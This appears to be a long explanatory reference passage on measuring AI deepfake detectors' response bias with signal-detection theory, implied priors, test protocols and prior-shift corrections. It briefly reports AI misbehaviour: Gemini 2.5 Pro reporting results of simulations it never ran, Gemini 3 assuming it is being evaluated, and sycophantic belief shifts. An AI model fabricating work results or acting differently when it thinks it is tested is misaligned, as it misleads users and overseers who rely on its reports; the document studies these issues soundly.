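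Twenty human reviewers, who could also answer "uncertain", flagged 60.3% of the fakes and 22.8% of the real clips. If "uncertain" counts as not flagging, their d' is about 1.0 and their c about 0.24. They told fake clips from real ones better than GPT-5.5 or Gemini did, and leaned towards "real" about as much as Gemini.

Changing the prompt can reverse a model's lean. When asked for a plain verdict, Alibaba's small Qwen3.5-4B flagged 85% of fakes and 81% of real clips as fake. When Liang and colleagues asked it to score five aspects of the clip before giving a verdict, it flagged 5.5% of fakes and 4.8% of real clips. Its criterion moved from about −1.0 (towards "fake") to +1.6 (towards "real"), though the frames were the same and it could hardly tell real from fake with either prompt. GPT-5.5 and Gemini changed very little between prompts. Because the prompt can matter this much, testing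 a model with one prompt isn't enough to establish its lean.

### Nineteen models and 1,667 adults

Kim and colleagues made the most complete comparison of models with people, using portraits. They tested 14 models in June 2026 and five newer ones in July. The 198 test images were 66 real photographs and two AI versions of each, made with ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3. Each model saw four labelled examples, two real and two AI, and then judged the images one at a time. The researchers weighted the scores so that real and AI images counted equally. The human results came from 1,667 adults aged 20 to 69, who had each judged 20 portraits from the same collection, half of them real.

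People were right 85% of the time on average. Their sensitivity fell with age, from a d' of 2.33 for people in their twenties to 0.87 for those in their sixties, but their criterion stayed near zero in every age group. The best July models were more sensitive than any age group, with a d' of 3.41 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 3.13 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The models' criteria ran from −1.10 for Claude Opus 4.8, which leaned most towards "AI", to +1.45 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which leaned most towards "real". Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 96% of the AI images but also 68% of the real photographs. Llama 4 Maverick accepted all but one of the real photographs but caught only 18% of the AI images. Fable 5 also leaned heavily towards "AI", with a criterion of −0.97, while GLM-4.6V, Mistral Medium 3.1 and GPT-5.4 leaned heavily towards "real". A few models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and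 GPT-5.6 Terra, were almost as balanced as people.

Leaning towards one answer can lower a model's accuracy even when it is good at telling real images from fake ones. Despite its higher sensitivity (d'), Fable 5 scored 88.6%, about the same as people in their twenties (88.5%), because it called 23% of real photographs AI. GPT-5.6 Sol, with a slightly lower d' and a milder lean, scored 92.8%. The lean would do more harm where fakes are less common. If both models kept the same error rates in a feed where 11% of items were fake, only about 35% of the items Fable 5 flagged would be fake, compared with about 88% for Sol.

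To see how stable the answers were, the researchers repeated the test five times with different labelled examples. On average, a model changed its answer at least once on 25.7% of the images. Fable 5 was the steadiest at 11.4%, while GPT-5.6 Terra changed its answer on 36.7%. Some of this is random variation between runs. When the researchers repeated the same prompt, GPT-5.5 changed 9.1% of its answers, compared with 11.4% with new examples. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 1.5% with the same prompt and 6.8% with new examples, so the examples clearly affected its answers.

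The models also stated their confidence. Most of the June models were overconfident, and Llama 4 Maverick was the worst, with an average confidence of 87.5 and a balanced accuracy of 58.3%. In July, the gap between confidence and accuracy was only 0.1 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7 points. The newer models' confidence also differed more between correct and incorrect answers. It was 9.3 points higher on correct answers for Fable 5 and 8.5 points higher for Sol. Better average confidence did not remove the lean, though. Fable 5 made all its errors on real photographs, which a figure averaged over both classes does not show.

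The test covers only one type of portrait and two generators from July 2025. The images have been online since August 2025, so some models may have been trained on them. Two of the four labelled examples were AI images, which gave both people and models a hint that fakes were common. A criterion near zero is right for an evenly mixed test but would be a mistake in most feeds.

### The prior that would justify a lean

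If the evidence for real items and for fakes follows two bell curves of equal width (the equal-variance model), the criterion c can be converted into a prior. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio for an item exactly at the observer's threshold is then c × d'. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of people telling AI teammates from human ones, uses this likelihood ratio to measure bias.

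With a prior of p, an observer makes the fewest errors by answering "fake" whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds (1 − p)/p, so

ln((1 − p)/p) = c × d'

Fable 5 called all 132 AI images fake, along with 15 of the 66 real photographs. Since z(100%) is infinite, Kim and colleagues add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. This gives a hit rate of 132.5/133 = 99.6% and a false-alarm rate of 15.5/67 = 23.1%, with z values of 2.673 and −0.734, so d' = 3.41 and c = −0.97. Their product is −3.3, so (1 − p)/p = e^−3.3 = 0.037 and p is about 96%, which means Fable 5 judged the portraits as an ideal observer would if about 96% of them were fake. For GPT-5.6 Sol, c × d' is 0.44 × 3.13 = 1.38, and p is about 20%.

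Neither Kim and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues calculate implied priors. The last column below and some of the values of d' and c are this reference's calculations from their published rates.

| Model and test | Fakes flagged | Real items flagged | d' | c | Implied prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, portraits | 100% | 23% | 3.41 | −0.97 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, portraits | 96% | 68% | 1.27 | −1.10 | 80% |
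| GPT-5.5, portraits | 79% | 5% | 2.42 | +0.42 | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, portraits | 87% | 2% | 3.13 | +0.44 | 20% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, portraits | 18% | 2% | 1.11 | +1.45 | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, crisis clips | 54% | 28% | 0.71 | +0.24 | 46% |
| GPT-5.5, crisis clips | 4% | 1% | 0.70 | +2.06 | 19% |

GPT-5.5's criterion is five times as high on crisis clips as on portraits, but its implied prior for fakes is only slightly lower on the clips. When the evidence is weak, even an observer who expects one item in five to be fake should almost always answer "real", so a model that misses 96% of fakes isn't necessarily assuming that fakes hardly exist.

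The implied priors are rough estimates. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of whether models can identify which words they produced, warns that when all hit rates are at ceiling, differences in d' (sensitivity) and c (response bias) reflect only differences in false alarm rates.

Fable 5 scored 132 hits out of 132, but its true hit rate could be as low as about 98%, which would reduce its implied prior to about 85%. Small samples also make low implied priors unreliable. When Kim and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum reasoning effort, it got one more image right in each of the three groups, and that alone halves its implied prior to about 10%. The formula also fails for a model that can't tell real from fake. BusterX++ answers "real" about 94% of the time, but its implied prior is 50% because its d' is zero.

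### Why a lean need not be a belief about prevalence

Like a detector's threshold, a criterion depends on how bad the observer considers each kind of error, as well as on the prior. Fable 5's criterion would be just as reasonable for an observer who thought half the portraits were fake but considered missing a fake 27 times as bad as a false alarm. Sol's would be reasonable for an observer with the same 50% prior who considered a false alarm four times as bad as a miss.

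Tuning after pre-training can also move the threshold without teaching a model anything about how common fakes are. *Represented but misread* (2026), which tested language models on AI and human texts, concludes that post-training changes how models turn their internal representations into answers. Kim and colleagues' results suggest something similar for images. GPT-5.4 caught AI images 39 percentage points less often than it recognized real ones, while for GPT-5.4-mini the two rates were almost equal. Claude Opus 4.8 leaned towards "AI" by 64 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by only 7. Models from one developer probably learn from similar web data, so the age of that data is unlikely to explain such large differences.

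*Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how separate a detector's signal can be from its threshold. The researchers used a model that places images and texts in the same mathematical space, and scored each image by whether it lay in the direction of "an AI-generated image" or "a real image". Without any training on labelled fakes, this gave an average AUC of 95.7% over 24 test sets. The score doesn't include a threshold, so the researchers chose one afterwards for their full detector, using equal numbers of real and generated images. With a second model, real paintings, 3D renders, screenshots and similar images scored 0.8 to 3.6 standard deviations higher than real photographs. A threshold that suits photographs would therefore produce a lean towards "fake" on real artwork, regardless of how common anyone believed fakes to be.

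Irrelevant features of a file can have the same effect. Skyra, another vision-language model tuned to detect AI video, receives a timestamp with each frame. In its training data, 53% of the fakes but 4% of the real clips ended at exactly 5.00 seconds. When Liang and colleagues replaced the timestamps with frame numbers and left the pictures unchanged, the share of real clips that one version of Skyra flagged as fake rose from 13% to 45%.

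Unfamiliar or better fakes can make a vision-language model seem to lean towards "real", as they do with detectors. With the five-aspect prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 74.5% of the fakes from one generator, LTX, but only 32.3% of those from another, Seedance 2.0. It flagged about 25% of the matching real clips in both cases. Its criterion is therefore zero for LTX and almost 0.6 for Seedance, even though only the fakes differ. The false-alarm rate reveals this because it does not change when only the fakes do. A model that became less suspicious would flag fewer real clips as well as fewer fakes.

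*VideoASMR-Bench* (2025), a test with videos of soothing sounds and textures, found that Gemini models were unusually bad at spotting fakes from Google's own generator, Veo. The researchers suspect that developers use their video-understanding models to score a generator's output during training, which would teach the generator to avoid whatever those models notice. If they are right, changing a model's prior would not remove this blind spot.

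### Do models lean towards "real"?

There is some evidence that models call fakes real because they learned from a world with few fakes. In the crisis-footage test, eight of the ten models leaned towards "real" when asked for a plain verdict, nine with the five-aspect prompt, and seven when asked for a rating and a verdict. These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because seven of the ten models are different sizes of Qwen3.5. But GPT-5.5 leaned the same way on every prompt, and on portraits too.

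There is also evidence that vision-language models fall back on what is usual. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered familiar images, for example by giving a dog a fifth leg or an Adidas logo a fourth stripe, and asked five models to count. The models were right on every unaltered image but on only 17% of the altered ones, where 76% of their answers were the usual number. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points, so the models could often see the change but gave the familiar answer when the scene suggested it. A default of "this is a photograph" could work the same way, but the study did not test that.

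The two Claude models are clear counterexamples on portraits, but Liang and colleagues did not test any Claude model on crisis footage. The models that lean towards "real" also don't behave as if only 1% of items were fake. With Sol's sensitivity, a prior of 1% would give a criterion of about 1.5 and a hit rate of 54%, but Sol caught 87% of the fakes.

That comparison may make the models look better than they would in ordinary use, because both studies told them that their task was to detect AI-generated media, which hints that fakes are likely. Someone who sends a chatbot a clip of an explosion and asks what happened gives no such hint. NewsGuard's questions were closer to ordinary use, but its test included no real videos for comparison. There seems to be no test that combines ordinary questions with both real and fake dramatic footage, and there seem to be no comparable results for models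 released since September 2026. For now, it is reasonable to hypothesize that models lean towards "real" on dramatic video, but not to generalize this to all vision-language models, so a particular model's lean should be measured before anyone tries to correct it.

### A short test protocol

1. Collect at least 500 real clips and 500 fakes on the same subjects. At moderate error rates, this gives c to within about 0.1, or less precisely if many clips show the same event. Include real events from before and after the end of the model's training data, and report them separately, because a model may reject real footage of an event it has never heard of.

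2. Remove the easy clues. Give real and fake clips the same format, resolution and range of lengths, and strip out watermarks, metadata and captions. Use fakes from several generators, including recent ones.

3. Show one clip at a time in a new conversation, with web search off. Upload the file instead of a link. Give no labelled examples and don't mention how many clips are fake.

4. Use several wordings, including an ordinary question such as "what does this show?", and reverse the order of the answers "real" and "fake". In the text study, *Represented but misread*, verdicts often depended on that order. Ask for a rating from 0 to 100 as well as a verdict, and record refusals separately.

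5. Calculate hits, false alarms, d' and c for each prompt and each generator, and the AUC from the ratings. To estimate uncertainty, resample whole events with all their clips, not individual clips.

6. Repeat part of the test after telling the model that both kinds of error are equally bad. If the criterion moves towards zero, the original lean probably came at least partly from how the model weighs errors.

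7. Compare the pattern with the table before changing anything.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| AUC near 50%, whatever the verdicts | The model cannot see the difference, and a new prior will not help |
| AUC well above 50%, few hits and very few false alarms | The threshold is too high for this material, because of the prior, error costs or tuning |
| AUC well above 50%, many hits and many false alarms | The threshold is too low, for the same possible reasons |
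| Fewer hits on new generators, false alarms unchanged | The fakes have changed |
| Hits and false alarms rise or fall together when the wording changes | The prompt is setting the lean |

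## Checking whether a model changes its prior when told the world has changed

A model's bias towards judging media real would matter less if the model became more suspicious as soon as someone told it that fakes were common. But most published evidence that models revise their answers is about single clips or the current date, and a model can update on both without changing its prior about how common fakes are.

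A model revises its judgment of a particular clip when it finds information about that clip, such as Full Fact's article tracing the fire video to Ajman. It revises its estimate of the current date when it learns how long ago its training data ended. It revises its estimate of the share of such clips that are fake when someone tells it the share or shows it through examples.

Suppose a model assumes that 10% of war clips are fake, and is as confident in this as if it had checked 100 clips and found 10 fakes. It then reads a fact-check showing that one clip is fake. The probability that this clip is fake might rise from 10% to 99%, an increase of 6.8 in log-odds. Its estimate of the share of fakes should rise only from 10 in 100 to 11 in 101, which adds 0.1 to the log-odds that the next clip is fake. If the model instead learns from a reliable count that half of war clips are now fake, those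 log-odds should rise by 2.2 for every war clip, including clips that no fact-checker has seen.

Telling a model the date has no single correct effect on its prior, because the year does not determine the share of fakes. A model whose training data suggested 2% might assign equal probability to 2%, 10% and 30% two years later. Its prior should then be their average, 14%, a rise of 2.1 in log-odds. A model that is told the date and still uses 2% is treating the share as certain not to have changed.

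### Corrections after a fact-check

The Full Fact trial that produced the list of 39 errors is the best record of chatbots updating on individual items. Reporters asked the chatbots each question just before publishing a fact-check and again after publication. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 through the application programming interfaces (APIs) that software developers use.

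Many of the 39 listed errors involve several models. Thirty-three come from before publication and account for 60 wrong answers by individual models. Of the six from after publication, five are errors that at least one model repeated. In the sixth, which is new, Grok withdrew a quotation it had wrongly attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and then denied that Mamdani was the mayor.

| Item | Wrong answers before the fact-check | After the fact-check |
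|---|---|---|
| AI image of a Ryanair cabin window | Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro called it real | All three corrected themselves |
| Green Party campaign video in Bengali | Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash took it for an election celebration | Both corrected themselves |
| AI image of burning ambulances | Grok called it real | Grok corrected itself |
| AI image of Earth from Artemis II | Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro called it real | Grok corrected itself, but both Gemini models repeated the error |
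| AI image of a human chain around an Iranian power plant | Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash called it real | Grok repeated the error |
| AI video of a cost-of-living protest | Grok called it real | Grok repeated the error |
| Real video of a march in September 2025 | ChatGPT and all three Gemini models dated it to May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated the error |
| Real video of the 2020 market fire | Gemini 3.1 Pro called it AI-generated | Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated the error |

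Full Fact does not give a correction rate. If the reporters repeated every question and listed every major error, only six of the 60 wrong answers recurred. The market fire is the only listed case in which a model labelled real footage as AI-generated. The list does not show whether Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to find the published article or found it and discounted it.

OpenAI replied that testing through an API does not reproduce the ordinary ChatGPT experience. Google also objected to the use of the "developer channel" and to the age of the models, and X did not respond. Full Fact says it sampled several versions because outsiders can't tell which one people are using in an app. The companies' objections affect any estimate of how often ordinary users get wrong answers, but they matter less for the before-and-after comparison, since Full Fact used APIs throughout. The reporters, however, did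 not specify a version of ChatGPT or Grok, so a company could have replaced the model between the two questions.

Corrections of this kind depend on someone having published the facts. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) found that chatbots failed on 25% of its questions in July 2025, down from 40% in June. It suggests that chatbots did worse in June because the fact-checks they could find had not kept up with breaking news.

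None of these corrections shows a change of prior. The chatbots often cited Full Fact's article about the claim in question, which is of little use for judging the next clip. To test for a change of prior, the reporters would have had to tell a model that fakes had become common and then ask about a clip that no one had checked. Even with access to every fact-check, a model should not treat them as a representative sample of media, because fact-checkers pick claims that already look doubtful.

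### The date, and events after the cut-off

Gemini 3 refused to update its assumed date when Karpathy told it the year. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* (2025) reports that the model's training data ended in 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. Once it could search, it accepted the date. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* (2025) quotes its reaction: "I am suffering from a massive case of temporal shock right now."

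These reports all go back to Karpathy's account, but other users describe similar behaviour. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that the earlier model attributed dates in 2025 to a faulty system clock. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) gives examples from February 2026, when Gemini 3 Pro could search the web, and reports that the model's final answers were nearly always reasonable. Asked who led the US Department of War, the model gave a reasonable answer, but its reasoning described the search results as resembling "alternate reality or satire". For other questions, it treated real news as a simulation, a forecast or a test.

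A correct answer about the present doesn't prove that a model has revised the assumptions that depend on the date. The models that van Adrichem and colleagues tested could state a new year while largely keeping their old verb tenses. Similarly, a model could answer "2026" and still judge clips by its 2023 prior. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Gemini 3 often assumes it is in an evaluation and that its surroundings are fabricated. If so, it might also treat a statement such as "30% of these clips are fake" as fabricated.

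The US capture of Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela, on 3 January 2026 shows a different failure. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reports that the magazine Wired asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about the capture shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time, and also asked the search service Perplexity. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity also denied the capture and suggested that sensational claims about it probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Gemini got it right.

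The Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) reports a second test two days later, in which ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the article concludes that the fault lay in how ChatGPT decided when to search. Perplexity told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which can lead it to spend less computation on an answer. Forcing a search would fix ChatGPT's apparent failure to look for the evidence, but it would not help Gemini 3 Pro, which had the evidence and treated it as fiction.

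The same event shows why a model has to judge an event and a picture of it separately. The European Broadcasting Union's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* (2026) reported that many of the photographs in circulation were fake, although the capture was real. No official image of Maduro in custody was available when it was published. A model that learned of the capture should have stopped treating such a picture as impossible. But it should also have expected most early pictures to be fake, because demand for them was enormous and there were no official ones.

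### Keeping the clip fixed

The direct way to test whether a model uses prevalence is to keep the clip the same and change only what the prompt states about where it came from. In one conversation, the prompt states that 10% of the clips in a collection are AI-generated. In another, it states 50%. Each time, the tester asks for the probability that the clip is synthetic. The evidence in the clip is the same in both conversations, so the likelihood ratio cancels out:

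required movement = log-odds of new prevalence − log-odds of old prevalence

observed movement = log-odds of new answer − log-odds of old answer

Going from 10% to 50% raises the log-odds by 2.20, from −2.20 to 0. Suppose the model answers 20% in the first conversation and 35% in the second. Its log-odds rose from −1.39 to −0.62. That increase of 0.77 is about a third of what Bayes' rule requires. The correct second answer would have been 69%. The tester can calculate this without knowing whether the clip is real.

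The next table extends the example to other stated shares, assuming the model always moves the same fraction of the required distance.

| Stated share of fakes | Answer under Bayes' rule | Answer of a model that moves a third of the way |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 10% | 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 49% | 29% |
| 50% | 69% | 35% |
| 90% | 95% | 54% |

A tester who tries several stated shares can plot the log-odds of the model's answers against the log-odds of the shares and fit a line. A slope of 1 matches Bayes' rule, a slope of 0 means the stated share has no effect on the answers, and a slope above 1 means the answers shift more than Bayes' rule implies. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used a similar slope to study how models revise their beliefs during repeated games. For Llama 3.1 70B, the slope was about 1 in early rounds and fell below 1 later, so the test is worth repeating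 late in a long conversation.

A model's default prior can be estimated by leaving the share of synthetic media out of the prompt and comparing the answer with those given at stated shares. If it matches the answer at a stated 30%, the default prior for this material is about 30%. This estimate depends less than a real-or-fake verdict does on how the model weighs calling real media fake against calling fake media real. The method fails if the model's answer barely changes with the stated share, because the answer without a figure could then match any of them.

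If a model gives only verdicts, the tester has to measure the criterion c across many clips. Under the bell-curve model, a rise of 2.2 in the log-odds of the prior should lower c by 2.2 ÷ d'. GPT-5.5 had a d' of only 0.70 on the crisis clips, so its c should fall from 2.06 to about −1.1. The share of fakes it flags would then rise from 4% to about 92%, and the share of real clips it flags from 1% to about 77%. Bayes' rule requires this many false alarms when a model distinguishes real from fake this poorly and treats both errors as equally bad, so the tester shouldn't count them as an overreaction.

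The prompt's wording can spoil the test. If it attributes the higher share to better generators, it also changes the likelihood ratio, because better fakes show fewer flaws. A low slope can also reflect reasonable distrust of the stated figure. If a model gives a user's claim of 50% an even chance of being right and otherwise stays at 10%, its prior should be 30%, which is 61% of the full movement in log odds. The prompt should therefore describe the figure as a reliable count. A separate version should attribute it to an anonymous user, because a model that accepts any figure would let someone discredit real footage by claiming that nearly all such clips are fake.

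A model may also change its estimate to please the user, which is called sycophancy. *BASIL* (2025) studies this by comparing models' belief changes with Bayes' rule. As a control, a tester can give the same high figure for a different collection, which should leave the model's answer almost unchanged.

How the tester asks can matter as much as the figure. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of two hospital workers, a man and a woman, was the doctor, before and after revealing that one had performed surgery. Both models combined their priors with the evidence about as well as people did. But when the researchers first asked how often doctors and nurses perform surgery, Claude's final answer was 100% in all 210 sessions. In the other order, its median was 95%. The fixed-clip test therefore needs the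 same order of questions each time. It also needs clips that are ambiguous to the model, because an answer of 100% has infinite log-odds.

Testing the date works in the same way, with undated scenes such as a storm or a traffic jam, so that a new date doesn't make the event more or less plausible. When the source changes, the model's shift can be compared with measured shares of synthetic media. The EU audit found 11% for risk-related searches and 32% for AI-related ones. By those figures, the model's log-odds that a clip is synthetic should rise by about 1.3 when the prompt changes the clip's stated source from a risk-related search to an AI-related one.

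No published study seems to have run the fixed-clip test on images, video or speech. Current detection studies usually leave prevalence out of the prompt. *TextFake* (2026), which tests detection on images containing text, gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 one fixed prompt. The prompt in *Fake-HR1* (2026), which trains a vision-language model to detect synthetic images, also doesn't state the share of fakes. Whether models update on prevalence for media is therefore unknown, and the nearest evidence comes from work on coins, puzzles and medicine.

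### How language models use stated base rates

Telling a model the base rate does not always have much effect. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, told small open models that a coin landed on heads a certain percentage of the time, then measured the probability they gave to "heads". Models without instruction tuning generally stayed at about 60% to 80% whatever the figure. Tuned models did somewhat better, mainly when the figure was 0% or 100%. Showing the models example flips worked better than stating the figure. Three flips improved the estimates markedly, although even 100 did not remove the error.

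*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) showed seven open models up to 100 coin flips, one at a time. The models' estimates usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Small models stayed too close to 50%, and large ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%. In a second task, the models had to work out a user's type from film ratings and then predict another rating. Larger models identified the type better but did not reliably make better predictions. Similarly, a model might infer from a conversation that fakes are common but not apply this when judging a particular clip.

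Newer models can do the arithmetic if they can reason step by step. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested models on invented protein families, giving them the prior for each family, the exact probabilities of each test result, and up to six results. All five models ended up far from the correct probabilities when they answered without step-by-step reasoning. The three that had a reasoning mode came very close when they used it, and their remaining errors were mostly calculation mistakes. On a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes reported the output of simulations it had never run. When it was able to run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the reference.

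A video clip does not come with a table of likelihoods, so the model has to supply its own. Filbry and colleagues' other task, a game of Twenty Questions about animals, is closer to this because it checked the models' conclusions against their own likelihoods. Reasoning helped here too, and Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. If a current reasoning model is given a reliable figure for the share of fakes and has to give a probability, it can therefore probably combine that figure with its own likelihoods correctly. It is much less certain that a model would use the figure when a user just asks what a clip shows.

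Filbry and colleagues also found that the same model can give incompatible probabilities in separate conversations. For almost every combination of model and rule, more than half of the judgments violated basic rules of probability. Within one conversation, the violation rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed-clip test needs separate conversations so that the first answer doesn't influence the second, which means it must average over many runs.

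In a medical version of this test, Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025) changed only the stated source of the cases. For *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance*, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet written descriptions of 322 radiology quiz cases. With no context, the model included the correct diagnosis among its three suggestions in 64.9% of cases. This rose to 70.2% when the prompt described the cases as quiz cases, in which rare diseases are more likely, and fell to 59.9% when it described them as patients at a primary care clinic. The case descriptions were identical, so the context changed the answers, and in the direction a change of prior would predict. But the prompts didn't give figures for how common the diseases were, so we can't tell whether the answers changed by the right amount.

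*Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, an older comparison of a language model with doctors, does allow that calculation. The model's median probability of pneumonia rose from 72% to 95% after a positive test, an increase of 2.0 in log-odds. The reference values, 25–42% before the test and 46–65% after it, correspond to an increase of only about 0.9. The model therefore started too high and moved about twice as far as it should have. The clinicians made the same two errors, starting at 80% and moving by 1.6.

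Models sometimes abandon their initial assumptions. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tracked the beliefs that models stated while searching for the best candidate in biochemical data, and concluded that the first results overwrote most of the prior. If models judged media this way, one striking flaw in a clip could lead them to disregard a correctly stated share of synthetic media.

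When a model isn't told the true share, its starting assumption can be far off. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, estimated this assumption for text classifiers by averaging their predictions over a set of examples. On one set of customer requests, the averages differed from the true class shares by at most 3 percentage points in total, but on financial sentiment the difference was 17 to 38 points. The same average is easy to calculate for unlabelled clips, but it reflects the model's errors of perception as well as its prior.

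### The ratio of real to fake examples

Examples in a prompt can also convey how common fakes are, but it is harder to define how much they should change the model's prior. Suppose a prompt contains eight labelled clips, and the model treats them as a random sample. If it has no firm view beforehand, its prior should be about 30% after seeing two fakes and about 70% after seeing six, a difference of 1.7 in log-odds. If it starts with the equivalent of 10 fakes in 100 clips, the two priors are 11% and 15%, a difference of only 0.3. But if the tester picked the examples by hand, the ratio carries no information about prevalence, and the prior should not change.

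The closest evidence on images is again medical. *BiasICL* (Xu, Janizek and colleagues, 2025) kept the number of example images constant and varied the share that showed disease. The average predictions of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rose almost linearly with that share, for both skin lesions and chest X-rays. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did the same for skin lesions, but it declined too many of the X-ray questions to give a reliable result. These models date from 2024. The study also reports only average predictions, while the fixed-clip test measures how predictions change on individual images.

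The models also learned different base rates for different groups of patients from the same prompt. When disease was more common among the examples of one skin tone, predictions of disease rose for new patients with that skin tone, and the gap between the groups reached about 30 percentage points. The gap was closer to 10 points between men and women in the X-rays, whom the models had more trouble telling apart. A prompt might therefore give a model one prior for children's cartoons and another for fashion videos, if the model can tell the two apart.

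When every example in a prompt has the same label, models may stop using the examples as evidence about a share. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six small text models eight descriptions of animals, all labelled "cat", and then a description of a dog. None of the models answered correctly more than 12% of the time. Qwen3-8B was right 42% of the time with seven "cat" labels and one "dog", but never with eight "cat" labels. For a model with no firm view beforehand, changing that one label from "dog" to "cat" should raise the prior for "cat" only from 80% to 90%, or by 0.8 in log-odds. Liu concludes that the models treat the labels they have seen as the complete list of possible answers. The six models had no instruction tuning, and a chat format reduced the effect in one tuned model.

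In the portrait study, Kim and colleagues changed the example images but always showed two real and two AI-generated ones, so they didn't test how the ratio affects a verdict. A test for media could use eight examples and vary the number of fakes from one to seven, so that both labels always appear. Half of the prompts should describe the examples as a random sample from the same feed as the clip being judged, and half as a selection made for teaching. A model that updates on prevalence would follow the ratio only in the random-sample prompts, whereas one that copies the most common label would follow it in both sets.

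## Correcting a detector when only the share of fakes has changed

When fakes become more common, a detector's operator can adjust its scores afterwards, without retraining it. The detector takes no instructions, so the operator can't tell it about the change. The adjustment is exact when label shift is the only change, meaning that fakes are more or less common than they were in training but look the same.

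### One constant for every score

Suppose a detector was trained on equal numbers of real and fake images, and it outputs 0.8 for a new image. If 5% of the images in the feed are fake, the operator can correct that score in three steps.

1. Divide out the training prior: 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6 for "fake", and 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 for "real".
2. Multiply in the new prior: 1.6 × 0.05 = 0.08, and 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38.
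3. Renormalize, so that the two numbers add up to 1: 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.38) = 17%.

If 60% of the images are fake, step 2 gives 0.96 and 0.16, and the corrected probability is 86%.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive the general formula from Bayes' rule. With p for the detector's output, t for the share of fakes in training and n for the new share, it is

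corrected probability = p × n/t ÷ [p × n/t + (1 − p) × (1 − n)/(1 − t)]

In log-odds this becomes a sum:

corrected log-odds = log-odds of p + log-odds of n − log-odds of t

If a detector trained on data with 50% fakes gives an output of 0.8, the output has log-odds of 1.39 and the training share has log-odds of 0. A new share of 5% adds −2.94, which gives −1.56, or a 17% probability that the item is fake. For a detector trained on data with 1% fakes and used on a feed with 30%, the constant added to the log-odds is 3.75, the same as the gap between the two observers of the market fire.

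The constant is the same for every item, so adding it doesn't change the order of the scores or the AUC. The correction therefore can't help a detector that fails to separate real from fake. An operator who only needs verdicts could leave the scores alone and move the threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 for the feed with 5% fakes, or to 0.4 for the one with 60%. Correcting the scores is better when other people will read them as probabilities.

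Any error in the new share carries over into the corrected score. With the EU audit's range of 8% to 14% for risk-related searches, an output of 0.8 could become anything from 26% to 39%.

### Estimating the new share from unlabelled items

Often nobody has measured the new share of fakes, but the operator has thousands of unlabelled items that the detector has already scored. For example, a detector trained on equal numbers of real and fake items might score a batch of 1,000, giving 600 items a score of 0.1 and 400 a score of 0.9.

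The average score, 0.42, is a first estimate of the share of fakes, but it is too close to 50% because every score still reflects the 50% training prior. The operator can use the formula above to correct the scores for a share of 42%, then average them again. This gives a better estimate, 0.39, which the operator uses to correct the original scores again, and so on.

| Round | Assumed share | Items scored 0.1 become | Items scored 0.9 become | New average |
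|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.420 |
| 2 | 0.420 | 0.074 | 0.867 | 0.391 |
| 3 | 0.391 | 0.067 | 0.853 | 0.381 |
| 4 | 0.381 | 0.064 | 0.847 | 0.377 |
| Limit | 0.375 | 0.063 | 0.844 | 0.375 |

At 0.375, the average equals the assumed share, so the estimate stops changing. The operator now has an estimate of the share of fakes and a corrected score for each item.

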